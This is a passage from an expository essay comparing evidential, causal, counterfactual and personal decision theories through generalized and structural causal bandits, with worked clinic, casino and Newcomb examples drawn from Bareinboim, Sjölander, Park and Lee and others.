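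Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee conclude that autonomy trades off against performance. A fully automatic system saves the manager's time but loses the information in his intentions. They therefore study systems that can consult people only a limited amount, such as a self-driving car that may ask for the driver's input during at most 10% of the journey. In the store, asking the manager on a random 10% of days would raise the score from 8.2 to 8.28.

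### Which counterfactual averages an experiment can reach

If stopping people before they act gives access to one kind of counterfactual, it might give access to others. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) work out which ones in *Counterfactual Realizability*. They assume that a patient, or a gambler's turn at a machine, can go through a given causal process only once. A doctor can't give a patient a drug and then go back in time and withhold it. Even after an antidote, the patient might have changed, for instance by building up a tolerance.

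Under this assumption, whether quantities can be measured together on one person depends on which variables appear among them and everything that leads to them in the causal graph. If the same variable appears twice under different conditions, no experiment can sample the combination. Otherwise, an experimenter with enough control over what each process receives can sample it.

An experiment can measure an act's mean reward among agents with a given inclination. The inclination forms naturally, and the reward process then runs once, with the act that the experimenter picked. Observing a gambler's results on both machines would require running the reward process twice, so the inspectors can learn that 45% of those about to play the first machine would win on the neighbouring one, but not how many of them would win on both.

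*Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) uses the test to sort quantities researchers might want. A trial can measure the effect of physical activity on the rate of diabetes, but not the probability that activity is the cause of a person's diabetes, because that probability concerns the same person with and without the activity. Researchers can only assume a value for it, such as zero if they are confident that activity never causes the disease.

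Some combinations that sound impossible pass the test. Suppose a college screens applicants with one program for admission and another for scholarships, and the applicant's name suggests their race. Auditors can put a different name on each program's copy of the application, then sample the admission decision under one name together with the scholarship decision under the other. By the same test, they could not sample the admission decision under both names, although this seems too strict for software that they can rerun from the same starting point.

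Raghavan and Bareinboim also show that clues other than the agent's inclination can be worth collecting. In their example, a woman wants to keep her social media use within a daily limit, and each evening she uses either her computer or her phone. The platform adapts to her hidden preferences. If she follows her inclination, she stays within the limit 65% of the time. If she ignores it, the best she can do is 70%. Choosing the best device for each inclination raises her success rate to 75%.

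She can do better still by noting her inclination, logging in briefly on a random device to see which advertisements appear, and then choosing the device for the evening. She learns more about the hidden state from the advertisements and succeeds 80% of the time. Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that no strategy based on quantities she can sample does better in bandits with this structure. The proof requires that the causal graph is known and, in particular, that the brief login has no effect of its own on the rest of her evening.

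In *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) ask what other counterfactual quantities researchers can calculate with data of this kind.

### A rival theory, or CDT with one more observation?

In a generalized bandit, the counterfactual decision criterion ranks acts by E[Y_a | I=i], as CDT does for an agent who knows her inclination. The two therefore give the same advice, even though the criterion looks like a third decision theory.

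The inequality is then a case of the more general fact that information can't lower the best average an agent can achieve if she is free to ignore it. In the casino, the information is worth the 15 points between CDT and the criterion. An evidentialist can gain those points too, since her theory and CDT coincide once the inclination is known and the act differs from it only through unrelated noise.

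Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee argue that an inclination differs from other context, such as a patient's age. The age is available whether the physician or an experimenter picks the treatment, but an ordinary experiment replaces the physician's intended choice without recording it, so researchers need a different kind of experiment to learn it. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl add that some variables are unsafe to condition on, and that telling which ones are safe requires knowledge of the causal structure. In Raghavan and Bareinboim's social media simulation, an algorithm that used the inclination and the advertisements only as context had much higher regret than one that took account of how they were related.

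These are good reasons for people who design experiments and learning algorithms to stop discarding data on inclinations, but not for a causal theorist who already knows her inclination to choose differently. In the 2015 simulations of the greedy casino, a version of Thompson sampling that treated the inclination as ordinary context had over 90% less regret than the standard version. The warning about unsafe variables applies mainly to records of people choosing for themselves. When an experimenter picks the acts at random, she can safely group people by anything fixed beforehand.

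Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl still make a substantial contribution. An agent usually looks for clues about her situation in the world around her, but they show that what she was about to do can also be a clue, even if she doesn't know why she wanted to do it.

### When the inclination is hard to read or won't stay still

The criterion requires the agent's inclination both to learn the averages and to make each new decision. With two acts, researchers can calculate the averages by subtraction without recording inclinations, but the agent must still know her inclination each time she chooses. A gambler who knows all four averages but can't tell which machine she was about to play goes back to winning 30% of the time.

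Raghavan and Bareinboim suggest that people may report their inclination after introspection, or reveal it through gestures just before they act. Either method can misidentify the inclination. If the reading is correct with probability r and errors are independent of the hidden state, a gambler in the greedy casino who plays against the reading wins with probability 0.15 + 0.30 × r. With 90% accuracy she wins 42% of the time, and with 50% accuracy she wins 30%, which is no better than ignoring the reading.

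With 20% accuracy she would win only 21% of the time, worse than CDT, because she would be applying averages for true inclinations to readings that are mostly false. If researchers had measured the averages using the same faulty readings, they would have advised her to follow the reading, and she would have won 39% of the time. The inequality holds for any clue fixed before the act, however poor, as long as the averages describe people with that clue.

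Asking people about their inclinations may also affect their outcomes. A gambler might sober up a little when an inspector questions her, which would change her odds at the machine.

A harder problem is that people change their minds as they think. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee allow for an agent who changes her intended act several times, and they count her final choice as her inclination. This works well if someone else intercepts her and she has never heard of the criterion.

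The criterion works badly for an agent who applies it to herself. Suppose a gambler is inclined to play the first machine, remembers that her impulses lose money, and decides on the machine next to it. If she then treats that decision as her inclination and reverses again, she plays the first machine and wins 15% of the time. Each further round of reflection flips the answer. She needs to count as her inclination the first impulse she had, before she thought about the criterion, and to use averages that researchers measured for first impulses.

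First impulses can also change with experience, but the proof that the criterion does at least as well as CDT assumes that adopting it leaves them unchanged. Suppose that, after some bad nights, drunk gamblers come to prefer the quiet machine, as sober ones already do. The machines and their odds stay the same, but a gambler's inclination now indicates only which machine is quiet, not whether the gambler is drunk. Gamblers who play against their inclination would then win (50 + 20)/2 = 35% of the time, which is more than the 30% they could get by ignoring it but less than the 45% expected from the old averages.

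## The full order, up to choosing by each agent's own outcome

Two gamblers with the same inclination can differ in which machine would pay them. Under the counterfactual decision criterion, they make the same choice because the criterion averages over everyone who shares an inclination. Personal decision theory (PDT) doesn't average, so each agent takes the act that would bring her the highest reward. In a generalized bandit where agents have correct beliefs, no rule yields a higher reward than PDT, so PDT is at the top of the order.

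### Personal decision theory

Sjölander motivates PDT by asking why an agent would care about any utility but her own. He suspects that some authors writing about CDT meant the individual's utility rather than a population average, but he found no clear statement of this in the literature.

PDT: choose the act a with the highest expected Y_a for this agent, according to her own model of herself

For an agent with hidden state u, act a yields exactly f_Y(a, u). A correct model therefore assigns that value probability 1, so the agent is certain of the outcome each act would bring her.

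Sjölander's Theorem 3 relies on the same two assumptions as the earlier theorems, correct beliefs and no direct effect of the rule on the reward:

E[Y_PDT] ≥ E[Y_d] for every rule d.

1. As in the proof of Theorem 2, Y_d = Y_{A(d)}, so a rule affects an agent's reward only through her act.
2. An agent who follows PDT knows f_Y(a, u) for every act and picks the largest, so she gets max_a f_Y(a, u).
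3. Under any other rule she takes some act a and gets f_Y(a, u), which can't exceed that maximum.
4. Averaging over all agents preserves the inequality.

Step 3 holds for each agent separately, so the theorem covers rules that vary from one agent to the next, including hunches and lotteries, which Theorem 2 could not cover. Ties don't affect the result, because an agent's tied acts bring her the same reward. Nobody loses when an official switches the population to PDT, whereas a switch from EDT to CDT can hurt some people while raising the average reward.

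Sjölander illustrates the gain with a version of the smoking problem in which smoking suits some people and not others. Utility is either high (1) or low (0), and nobody is indifferent. Let p10 be the share of people who do well only if they smoke, and p01 the share who do well only if they don't. (His printed definition swaps the subscripts, but his calculation uses them this way.) If p10 is the larger share, everyone smokes under CDT, and average utility is p10. Under PDT, people smoke only if they benefit from it, and average utility is p10 + p01 = 1. With p10 = 0.6, switching from CDT to PDT raises the share who do well from 60% to 100%, and the 40% who gain are the people who do well only if they don't smoke.

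### Sets of rules inside larger sets

The best rule in a set does at least as well as the best rule in any subset. Most of the order follows from this once we sort the rules by what they can respond to.

A constant rule chooses the same act for every agent, so it is a special case of a rule that chooses based on the agent's inclination. Any rule based on inclination is in turn a special case of a rule based on the hidden state and the chance variation V, because those two together determine the inclination. V doesn't affect the reward, so the best rule in this largest set can ignore V and use only the hidden state.

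CDT selects the best constant rule, the counterfactual criterion the best rule based on inclination, and PDT the best rule of all. EDT also selects a constant rule, though not always the best one. In terms of average reward, then,

EDT ≤ CDT ≤ counterfactual criterion ≤ PDT.

Following the inclination can't beat the criterion, so it can't beat PDT either.

The medical statisticians Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026) apply the same argument to series of treatment decisions in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*. In this setting, a further set of rules fits in between. An "initiation regime" follows the physician up to some point, which may differ between patients, and an algorithm after that. Always following the physician and never doing so are both special cases, so the best initiation regime does at least as well as either. Rules that consult the physician at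 every stage form a still larger set.

Their closest real example is a 1998 trial of anticoagulant dosing. Physicians chose the doses for 79% of patients in the computer's group during the first three weeks, until the computer had enough history for the clinicians to trust it. That group came closer to the target for blood clotting than patients under standard care. The trial compared a mixture of physician and computer with physicians alone, so it doesn't show whether the mixture also beats the computer alone.

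### An example with five different scores

Every inequality in the order can be strict in a single problem. Suppose half the agents incline to act 1 and half to act 0, with these mean rewards:

| Inclination | Act 1 | Act 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Act 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Each reward is 0 or 1. Among agents with the same inclination, the reward one act would bring is independent of the reward the other would bring.

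Leaving lotteries aside, only four rules use nothing beyond the inclination:

- Follow the inclination: (0.3 + 0.2)/2 = 0.25
- Always take act 1: (0.3 + 0.4)/2 = 0.35
- Always take act 0: (0.7 + 0.2)/2 = 0.45
- Reverse the inclination: (0.7 + 0.4)/2 = 0.55

EDT compares the average outcomes among people who acted on their inclinations, 0.3 for act 1 and 0.2 for act 0. It chooses act 1 for everyone, which yields an average of 0.35. CDT compares the averages that would result if everyone took the same act, 0.35 for act 1 and 0.45 for act 0, and chooses act 0. The counterfactual criterion chooses the act each person was not inclined to take, which yields an average of 0.55.

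Under PDT, an agent goes without a reward only if neither act would have brought her one. The probability of this is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 among agents inclined to act 1 and 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 among agents inclined to act 0, so the average reward under PDT is 1 − (0.21 + 0.48)/2 = 0.655. PDT does better than the criterion because some agents would get a reward only from the act that is worse for their group. For example, act 0 is much better overall for agents inclined to act 1, but 9% of them would get a reward only from act 1.

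### Following one's inclination has no fixed place

Following inclination comes last in this example, but different numbers can put it ahead of CDT. Suppose agents inclined to act 1 average 0.6 on that act and 0.5 on act 0, while agents inclined to act 0 average 0.4 on that act and 0.1 on act 1. Following inclination earns (0.6 + 0.4)/2 = 0.50. CDT chooses act 0 for everyone and earns (0.5 + 0.4)/2 = 0.45. EDT chooses act 1 for everyone, because agents who follow their inclination average 0.6 on act 1 and 0.4 on act 0, and it earns (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35. So across generalized bandits as a class, following inclination neither dominates nor is dominated by EDT or CDT.

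*Counterfactual Realizability and Decision-Making*, by Raghavan and Bareinboim, simulates a drug court in which both cases occur. A judge assigns offenders to counselling or peer support, aiming to prevent them from reoffending within three months. He succeeds with 75% of high-risk offenders and 25% of low-risk offenders. In either group, giving everyone the better treatment would succeed 60% of the time. The paper's averages imply that a fifth of the offenders are high-risk.

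| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Follow the judge | 35% |
| Give everyone the better treatment | 60% |
| Follow the judge for high-risk offenders, otherwise give the better treatment | 63% |
| Follow the judge for high-risk offenders, otherwise do the opposite | 75% |

The last row beats the third because the judge is wrong so often about low-risk offenders. When there are only two acts, every agent takes one if she follows her inclination and the other if she reverses it, so the average rewards of those two rules add up to the same total as the average rewards of the two constant rules. That total is 0.80 in both numerical examples above. If following the inclination earns less than the worse constant rule, reversing it must therefore earn more than the better one.

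Something similar can happen over a long series of decisions. *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) simulates a physician who sees a patient's steroid level, mood and economic circumstances but treats her worse than a random choice would. An automated agent that sees only the steroid level does no better than random, even with a complete model of how the patient responds. When the agent also learns what the physician intends to do, it outperforms every other policy in the simulation.

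Outside simulations, whether physicians or an algorithm choose better depends on what information each has. Laurendeau and colleagues cite a 2015 comparison in which more patients with major depression recovered under an algorithm than under physicians' own choices. They also point out that physicians notice things often missing from records, such as frailty or early signs of drug toxicity, and can then do better than an algorithm learned from a perfect experiment.

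### When the rules tie

Four problems show where the inequalities become equalities. In this version of the two-strain disease problem, the physician's hunches are always right, and EDT and CDT break ties by giving everyone the same drug. The slot machines pay out independently, one 60% of the time and the other 50%, and half the gamblers lean towards each machine for reasons unrelated to the payouts.

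| Rule | Five-score example | Clinic | Two strains | Slot machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the inclination | 25% | 30% | 100% | 55% |
| EDT | 35% | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| CDT | 45% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Counterfactual criterion | 55% | 40% | 100% | 60% |
| PDT | 65.5% | 40% | 100% | 80% |

EDT and CDT tie when they choose the same act, or different acts with equal interventional means. CDT ties with the counterfactual criterion when the same act is best for every inclination, which is always the case without confounding. *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet, 2022) states the corresponding result for physicians and algorithms. So if asking a physician what he would do raises the best achievable average outcome, some hidden factor must influence both the physician and the outcome.

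Confounding doesn't guarantee a gain, though. In Park and Lee's clinic, treatment 0 is at least as good as any other for every patient, so even choosing with complete knowledge of the patient can't do better than CDT.

The counterfactual criterion ties with PDT when the act it recommends for an inclination is best for every agent with that inclination, except for a share too small to affect the average. Whether they tie has little to do with confounding. In the two-strain problem, the hunch reveals everything that matters about the patient, so the criterion matches PDT. In the slot-machine problem, nothing confounds the choice, yet PDT wins 20 percentage points more often than any other rule.

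### Does the order rank theories or information?

A gambler with correct PDT beliefs gains those 20 points because she knows in advance what each machine would pay on this pull, including the result of any random process inside it. She loses only when both machines would fail, which happens 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time. A gambler who followed CDT or EDT with the same knowledge would play the same machine.

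This supports a serious objection to reading Theorem 3 as a victory for PDT. Under the assumption of correct beliefs, PDT agents already have the answer, while the others have only averages. If all a PDT agent knows about herself is her inclination, her most accurate expectation for act a is E[Y_a | I=i], and she does what the counterfactual criterion recommends. If she doesn't know even her inclination, she can use only the population average, and she does what CDT recommends. From CDT upwards, the agents in the order use the same method with more and more information. Stensrud and colleagues acknowledge this in their own setting, calling the advantage of the better-informed rule "not surprising".

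The objection leaves the comparison between EDT and CDT standing, because CDT keeps its place above EDT when both use the same information.

PDT is still useful as a benchmark. In Sjölander's smoking case, the gap between CDT and PDT is the most that could be gained from facts that distinguish one person from another. Only such facts could raise CDT above p10, since a larger study of the population would just estimate p10 more precisely.

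PDT is riskier as advice. Suppose people in the smoking case judge their own type correctly with probability r, whichever type they are, and act as if that judgement were certain. A share r of them then does well. With p10 = 0.6, they need to be right more than 60% of the time to beat CDT. If smoking suited 95% of people, they would need to be right more than 95% of the time. An official who taught PDT to people who overestimate their self-knowledge could leave them worse off than if everyone took the act that is best on average.

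Rules further up the order also need information that is harder to obtain. Laurendeau and colleagues show that, for a series of treatments, researchers can use physicians' records and a conventional randomized trial to find the best rule that ignores the physicians' intentions, but not the best initiation regime. They can find that regime with a trial that patients enter at different times, with their earlier treatments on record. A rule that consults physicians throughout requires them to keep stating their intentions after the algorithm has taken over, and Laurendeau and colleagues doubt that the physicians' answers would stay reliable once the algorithm had repeatedly overruled them.

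Experiments can't directly measure what PDT would earn because, by Raghavan and Bareinboim's result, they can't sample one agent's rewards from two different acts together. The five-score example therefore assumed, without any trial that could check it, that the two rewards were independent. Among agents inclined to act 1, the share who would get a reward from at least one act could be as low as 70%, if everyone rewarded by act 1 would also be rewarded by act 0, or as high as 100%, if nobody would be rewarded by both. Among agents inclined to act 0, the range is 40% to 60%. PDT could therefore earn anything from 0.55 to 0.80, and at 0.55 it does no better than the counterfactual criterion. Researchers can raise that lower limit only by finding something else to observe about the agents before they act, such as a test result that helps predict which act will work.

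## Problems with several variables, where leaving one alone can be best

So far the agent has chosen a single act. In many real problems, several linked variables affect the reward, and the agent has to decide which to set and what values to give them. Setting more of them can reduce her reward, because a variable she leaves alone may respond to the hidden state in a way that she can't.

In their introduction to causal reinforcement learning, Bareinboim and colleagues treat whether and where to intervene as a separate learning task. The usual model for it is the structural causal bandit, which Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim introduced in 2018. An arm here is a choice of which variables, if any, to set and to what values. With n binary variables, there are 3^n arms, because the agent can set each variable to 0, set it to 1 or leave it alone. She knows the causal diagram, which shows which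 variables may affect others and which may share a hidden cause, but she doesn't know the equations or the probabilities.

### The nurse and the guide

Park and Lee give a small example with two variables, X1 and X2:

X1 := U1

X2 := X1 ⊕ U2

Y := X2 ⊕ U2

The symbol ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. U1 and U2 are hidden and independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

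The variables can describe the earlier disease with two strains. The strains and the drugs are both numbered 0 and 1, and each drug cures the strain with the other number. A nurse tests each patient's strain (U2) and looks up the drug (X2) in a guide (X1). Guide 1 is correct, and guide 0 has the drugs swapped. Each guide happens to be used in half the wards. An official can impose a guide, a drug or both, but never sees the test results.

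| What the official sets | Patients cured |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| Guide 0 | 0% |
| Guide 1 | 100% |
| Either drug | 50% |
| Either guide and either drug | 50% |

If the official imposes guide 1 and leaves the drug to the nurse, every patient gets the right drug. If the official also imposes a drug, the drug no longer depends on the patient's strain, and half the patients get the wrong drug.

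An EDT adviser would not see this in the clinic's records. Everyone treated under guide 1 recovered, whichever drug they got, so the observational mean for "guide 1 and drug 1" is 100%, while the interventional mean is 50%. An EDT adviser is therefore indifferent between imposing guide 1 alone and imposing a drug as well, but a CDT adviser strictly prefers imposing guide 1 alone.

### What the diagram alone can rule out

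The diagram for this clinic has arrows from guide to drug and from drug to recovery, and a hidden common cause of drug and recovery. The official can discard five of her nine arms without knowing any of the numbers. To do so, she needs two of the three rules of Pearl's do-calculus, which gives the conditions for replacing one interventional probability with another.

Rule 3 allows her to drop an intervention that can no longer reach the reward once her other interventions are in place. When she has picked the drug, the guide makes no difference:

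E[Y | do(X1, X2)] = E[Y | do(X2)]

The four arms that set both variables therefore duplicate the two that set only the drug, which leaves five.

Rule 2 allows her to exchange setting a variable for observing it, as long as no back-door path connects it to the reward. Nothing affects both the guide and recovery, so patients who happen to be on a ward with guide 1 do as well as patients would if she imposed it. Doing nothing then earns a weighted average of what the two guides earn:

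E[Y] = P(X1=0) E[Y | do(X1=0)] + P(X1=1) E[Y | do(X1=1)]

An average can't exceed its largest term, so the better guide does at least as well as doing nothing. That leaves four arms.

The same argument fails for the drug, because the nurse chooses it by strain, which confounds it with recovery.

Leaving a variable alone can beat setting all of the reward's direct causes only if some hidden factor affects both the reward and a variable upstream of it. Park and Lee prove that without such confounding, setting all the direct causes to their best values does at least as well as any other intervention. Leaving some of those causes alone would only average over their values.

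### Sets that could be best

These eliminations lead to two definitions from Lee and Bareinboim. The first is a minimal intervention set, a set of variables that no smaller part of it can replace. A part can replace the whole set if setting only that part earns the same mean reward as setting all of it, for every choice of values and in every model that fits the diagram. A quick test is whether each variable in the set has a chain of arrows to the reward that avoids the set's other members. The pair of guide and drug fails because the guide reaches recovery only through the drug. The empty set, the guide alone and the drug alone all pass. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026) proves a version of this test for problems with several rewards.

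A possibly optimal minimal intervention set has to meet a further condition. In at least one model that fits the diagram, its best setting must earn strictly more than the best setting of every other minimal set. Checking every model is impossible, but Lee and Bareinboim found an equivalent test on the diagram:

1. Delete every arrow into the variables in the set, along with their hidden links to other variables.
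2. Keep only the reward and the variables that can still affect it.
3. Start a "territory" containing only the reward. Add every variable connected to it by hidden common causes, then everything downstream of those variables, and repeat until nothing more joins.
4. Find the "border", which consists of the variables outside the territory that have an arrow into it.
5. The set is possibly optimal exactly when it is identical to the border.

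| Set | Territory | Border | Possibly optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Recovery, drug | Guide | No |
| Guide | Recovery, drug | Guide | Yes |
| Drug | Recovery | Drug | Yes |

Variables on the border share no hidden cause with the territory, so rule 2 applies to them, and fixing them at their best values can't lower the expected reward. Variables inside the territory may carry information about the hidden state, and fixing them might destroy that information.

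The test keeps both the guide and the drug, and no cleverer reading of the diagram could choose between them. To see why, keep the first two equations and change the third to

Y := X2 + U2

Drug 1 now adds one point of health for everyone, drug 0 does nothing, and patients with strain 1 start one point healthier. The diagram is unchanged.

| What the official sets | Mean reward, first model | Mean reward, second model |
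|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 1 |
| Guide 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Guide 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drug 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drug 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

In the second model, the nurse gives drug 1 to half the patients under either guide, and matching drugs to strains no longer helps. The official should impose drug 1 on everybody. An official who knows only the diagram can safely ignore the other five arms, but she has to try both guides and both drugs, or learn more about how they work.

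### When a variable is out of reach

Often an agent can measure a variable but can't set it. A doctor, for instance, can assign a treatment but can only measure how the patient's body responds. Park and Lee work through a case in which X1 affects X2, X2 affects the reward, and a hidden factor influences both X1 and the reward. X1 could be the treatment and X2 the body's response.

| What the agent sets | Mean reward |
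|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4375 |
| X1 to 0 | 0.475 |
| X1 to 1 | 0.525 |
| X2 to 0 | 0.45 |
| X2 to 1 | 0.55 |

If the agent can set both variables, only setting X2 alone or doing nothing could be optimal. The diagram rules out setting X1 because some setting of X2 always does at least as well. If she can't set X2 and just removes that option, she will do nothing and earn 0.4375, although setting X1 to 1 would earn 0.525. She has to redo the test on a diagram without X2, in which X1 points straight to the reward. Setting X1 could then be optimal, because the intervention that ruled it out is no longer available.

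### Partly known diagrams

All of this assumes that the agent knows the diagram, but observational data rarely show which diagram is correct. Different diagrams can imply the same independences among the observed variables, and then no amount of observation can distinguish them.

Park and Lee therefore start from a graph that leaves the undetermined ends of its arrows blank, so it stands for a class of diagrams. Their algorithm finds every set that is possibly optimal in at least one member of the class. The list is longer than it would be for a single known diagram, but it always contains a best arm. The algorithm resolves only the blank ends next to the reward and the variables in the set it is checking, so it doesn't have to go through the diagrams one by one.

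It is easy to make mistakes when combining possibilities from different diagrams. Suppose the graph connects A to the reward Y and Y to B, and the data rule out the diagram in which A and B both point to Y. Either variable might affect the reward, but they can't both do so. Setting A and B together can then look worthwhile when compared with each alternative separately, even though in every remaining diagram setting at least one of them has no effect on the reward. Park and Lee give a counterexample to a test for such cases from Park's earlier work.

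The simulations covered six problems, with 50,000 rounds and 100 runs for each. In the most favourable problem, which had ten variables, keeping only the possibly optimal sets cut the list from 19,683 arms to 54, and average regret under Thompson sampling fell from 4,930 to 31. The list of possibly optimal sets gave the lowest regret in all six problems with both learning algorithms.

Removing fewer arms didn't always help. In one problem, keeping every set that was minimal in some diagram reduced the number of arms from 2,187 to 627, but one of the two algorithms did slightly worse than with the full list (4,375 against 4,195). The simulations also gave the agent the correct class of diagrams. An agent who had to estimate the class from a limited sample could get it wrong and discard the best arm.

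### Data from somewhere else

Records from another hospital can also shorten the list, even if they don't pin down the effect of any treatment. Suppose the outcome is recovery or no recovery. Then

P(A=a, Y=1) ≤ P(Y=1 | do(a)) ≤ P(A=a, Y=1) + 1 − P(A=a)

By consistency, the patients who took a and recovered count towards both limits. The recovery rate under a is at its lower limit if none of the other patients would have recovered under a, and at its upper limit if all of them would have. In the original clinic, where the oldest fifth got treatment 0 and none of them recovered, the recovery rate if everyone got treatment 0 must lie between 0% and 80%. For treatment 1, it must lie between 30% and 50%. The true rates are 40% for treatment 0 and 30% for treatment 1. We can't tell from the records alone which treatment is better, despite the gap in the raw rates.

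Park and Lee compute such bounds by combining data from several places. The researcher marks on the diagram which mechanisms may differ between a source and the target, and the algorithm uses source data only for the mechanisms they share. The agent can skip an arm if its upper bound is below another arm's lower bound. In one of their examples with six arms, one arm has a lower bound of 0.8325, while two others have upper bounds of 0.794 and 0.796, so the agent drops those two before the first round.

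Results from interventions that the agent can't carry out are useful here too. An agent with more options can do at least as well as one with fewer, so any upper bound on her expected reward with extra options also holds without them. If another hospital has experimented on a variable that she can't change, its results may therefore give an upper bound on the expected reward of her own arms.

In simulations of three problems, with 10,000 rounds and 1,000 runs each, average regret fell as follows.

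| Arms the algorithm considers | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 247.1 (9 arms) | 67.1 (3 arms) | 248.6 (27 arms) |
| Possibly optimal sets only | 94.8 (6 arms) | 67.1 (3 arms) | 132.7 (7 arms) |
| Those that also survive the bounds | 13.0 (4 arms) | 55.4 (3 arms) | 32.2 (4 arms) |

The last row overstates the effect of the bounds, because that version also used a new formula for deciding when to explore. When both versions used the new formula, dropping arms cut regret from 38.1 to 13.0 in the first problem and from 74.1 to 32.2 in the third.

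In the second problem, the new formula lost 63.8 without any bounds. Surprisingly, it lost 123.9 when the algorithm used each arm's own bounds but not the ceiling from impossible interventions, although all the bounds were correct. The worst arm had the loosest bounds, so its ceiling was higher than the best arm's, and the algorithm kept choosing it. Adding the common ceiling from impossible interventions reduced the loss to 55.4. These bounds were computed from exact probabilities. Bounds estimated from a few hundred patient records would be uncertain.

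### Sending different values along different arrows

An ordinary intervention sets a variable to one value, which everything downstream receives. Sometimes an experimenter can do better by sending different values to different parts of the system downstream. In Park and Lee's hospital example, a physician and an AI scoring tool both assess a patient from a report of the patient's health. The hospital could give the physician the current report and the tool a report describing the patient's likely health after taking up exercise. Such "counterfactual actions" are possible as long as no mechanism has to run twice on the same patient.

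They can earn more than any ordinary intervention. In a numerical example, W affects the reward both directly and through a chain from W to Z to X, and a hidden factor influences both Z and the reward.

| Action | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| Leave everything alone | 0.225 |
| Set W to 0 | 0.237 |
| Set W to 0 and X to 1 | 0.82 |
| Send 0 from W to the reward and 1 from W to Z | 0.885 |

When W sends a 0 directly to the reward, the reward is usually 1 if X differs from the hidden factor. The factor is 0 in 90% of cases, so fixing X at 1 works well most of the time, but in the other 10% the mean reward is only 0.1. If the agent instead sends a 1 to Z and leaves X alone, X tends to take the opposite value to the factor, and the mean reward in those same cases is 0.748. Setting W to 1 on both routes would have the same effect on X, but the reward would then usually be 0 when X differs from the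 factor, and the overall mean would be 0.115. The agent therefore does best by sending 0 to the reward and 1 to Z, and leaving X alone.

The drawback of counterfactual actions is that they add arms. In the largest diagram Park and Lee use to test them, which has seven variables, the possibly optimal ordinary sets give 36 arms. Counterfactual actions give 187, which an extended version of the border test reduces to 52.

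### What counts as an option

CDT can only rank the acts on the agent's list. In the nurse's clinic, if an official thinks of her decision as a choice between two drugs, CDT ranks them equally, and she cures half the patients. If her list includes imposing a guide and leaving the drug alone, CDT ranks guide 1 highest, and she cures everyone. Her beliefs about the clinic can be correct in both cases.

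The results of the earlier single-variable problems also depended on which options were listed. In one of them, agents who followed their inclinations earned 0.50 on average, while CDT gave everyone the same act and earned 0.45. If an official added "let people do what they were going to do" as a third option, its interventional mean would be 0.50 and CDT would recommend it. When that option is always listed, following one's inclination can never beat CDT. The counterfactual decision criterion still does at least as well as both.

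I don't think this undermines the proof that no constant rule beats CDT. The proof works for any list of acts, but it compares CDT only with rules that choose from the same list. If two advisers start from different lists, the one who follows EDT may well do better. Suppose she considers only the two guides, while her colleague, who follows CDT, considers only the two drugs. Nothing confounds the guide with recovery, so she uses the records to choose guide 1, and all her patients recover, compared with half of his.

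## Predictors that respond to how the agent decides

Newcomb's problem stops being a generalized bandit if the predictor can tell how people decide. People who follow causal decision theory can then earn far less than those who follow evidential decision theory.

### Two thresholds

Let R be the predictor's accuracy, the same for people who take one box and people who take both. EDT values the two acts as follows:

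One box: 1,000,000 × R

Both boxes: 1,000 + 1,000,000 × (1 − R)

Taking one box has the higher expected payoff once R exceeds 0.5005. In general, with x dollars in the transparent box and z dollars at stake in the opaque one, the threshold is 1/2 + x/(2z). Below it, EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. Nozick presumed that at 60% accuracy everyone would take both boxes, but Neal thinks many people would still take one.

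The accuracy threshold determines what followers of EDT do. What they earn is a separate question, and Sjölander answers it by asking, as before, what people would get if an official imposed a rule on everyone. Let q_d be the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing when rule d is in force. Then

E[Y_CDT] = 1,000 + 1,000,000 × (1 − q_CDT)

E[Y_EDT] = 1,000,000 × (1 − q_EDT)

These formulas assume that R is above 0.5005, so that EDT's followers take one box. Δ is q_CDT − q_EDT, the amount by which switching the population from EDT to CDT shifts the prediction. CDT's followers earn more only if Δ is below x/z, which is 0.001 here. If the switch leads the predictor to leave two more boxes in a thousand empty, people gain $1,000 each but lose $2,000 on average.

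R and Δ can be very different because R describes a correlation among people as they are, whereas Δ is the effect of changing them. Suppose half the population now takes one box and the predictor is right about 99% of each half, so half the opaque boxes are full. She relies on traits that no decision rule can alter, such as age, for most people. She reads the decision rule of everyone else, again with 99% accuracy.

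| Share of people whose rule she reads | Δ | Everyone follows CDT | Everyone follows EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | $501,000 | $500,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.00098 | $500,510 | $500,490 |
| 1% | 0.0098 | $496,100 | $504,900 |
| 100% | 0.98 | $11,000 | $990,000 |

In the top row, Newcomb's problem is a generalized bandit with the same amounts as the smoking lesion example. People who now take one box average $990,000 and those who take both average $11,000, but CDT would earn $1,000 more if everyone followed it. In the other rows, the problem is no longer a bandit, and the ranking reverses once the predictor reads the decision rule of about one person in a thousand.

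Personal decision theory (PDT) falls in the ranking along with CDT. It also recommends taking both boxes, because each person gets $1,000 more that way whatever the opaque box contains. Sjölander assumes that the predictor treats two rules alike if they make everyone take the same act, so CDT and PDT earn the same. He concedes that followers of one theory might in principle be harder to predict than followers of the other.

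EDT isn't guaranteed to rank first either. Suppose everyone currently decides by tossing a coin that the predictor can't foresee. She is then right half the time, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. But if she can predict the choices of agents who follow a fixed rule with 99% accuracy, imposing EDT or CDT earns $11,000 on average, compared with $990,000 for a rule of always taking one box.

### A predictor someone could build

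Sjölander gives age, sex and education as examples of what a predictor might use without reading the agent's decision rule. But a person's eye movements, body language or neural activity might reveal how she decides. In an August 2026 analysis, Neal works out in detail how a predictor could succeed using only statistics about categories of people.

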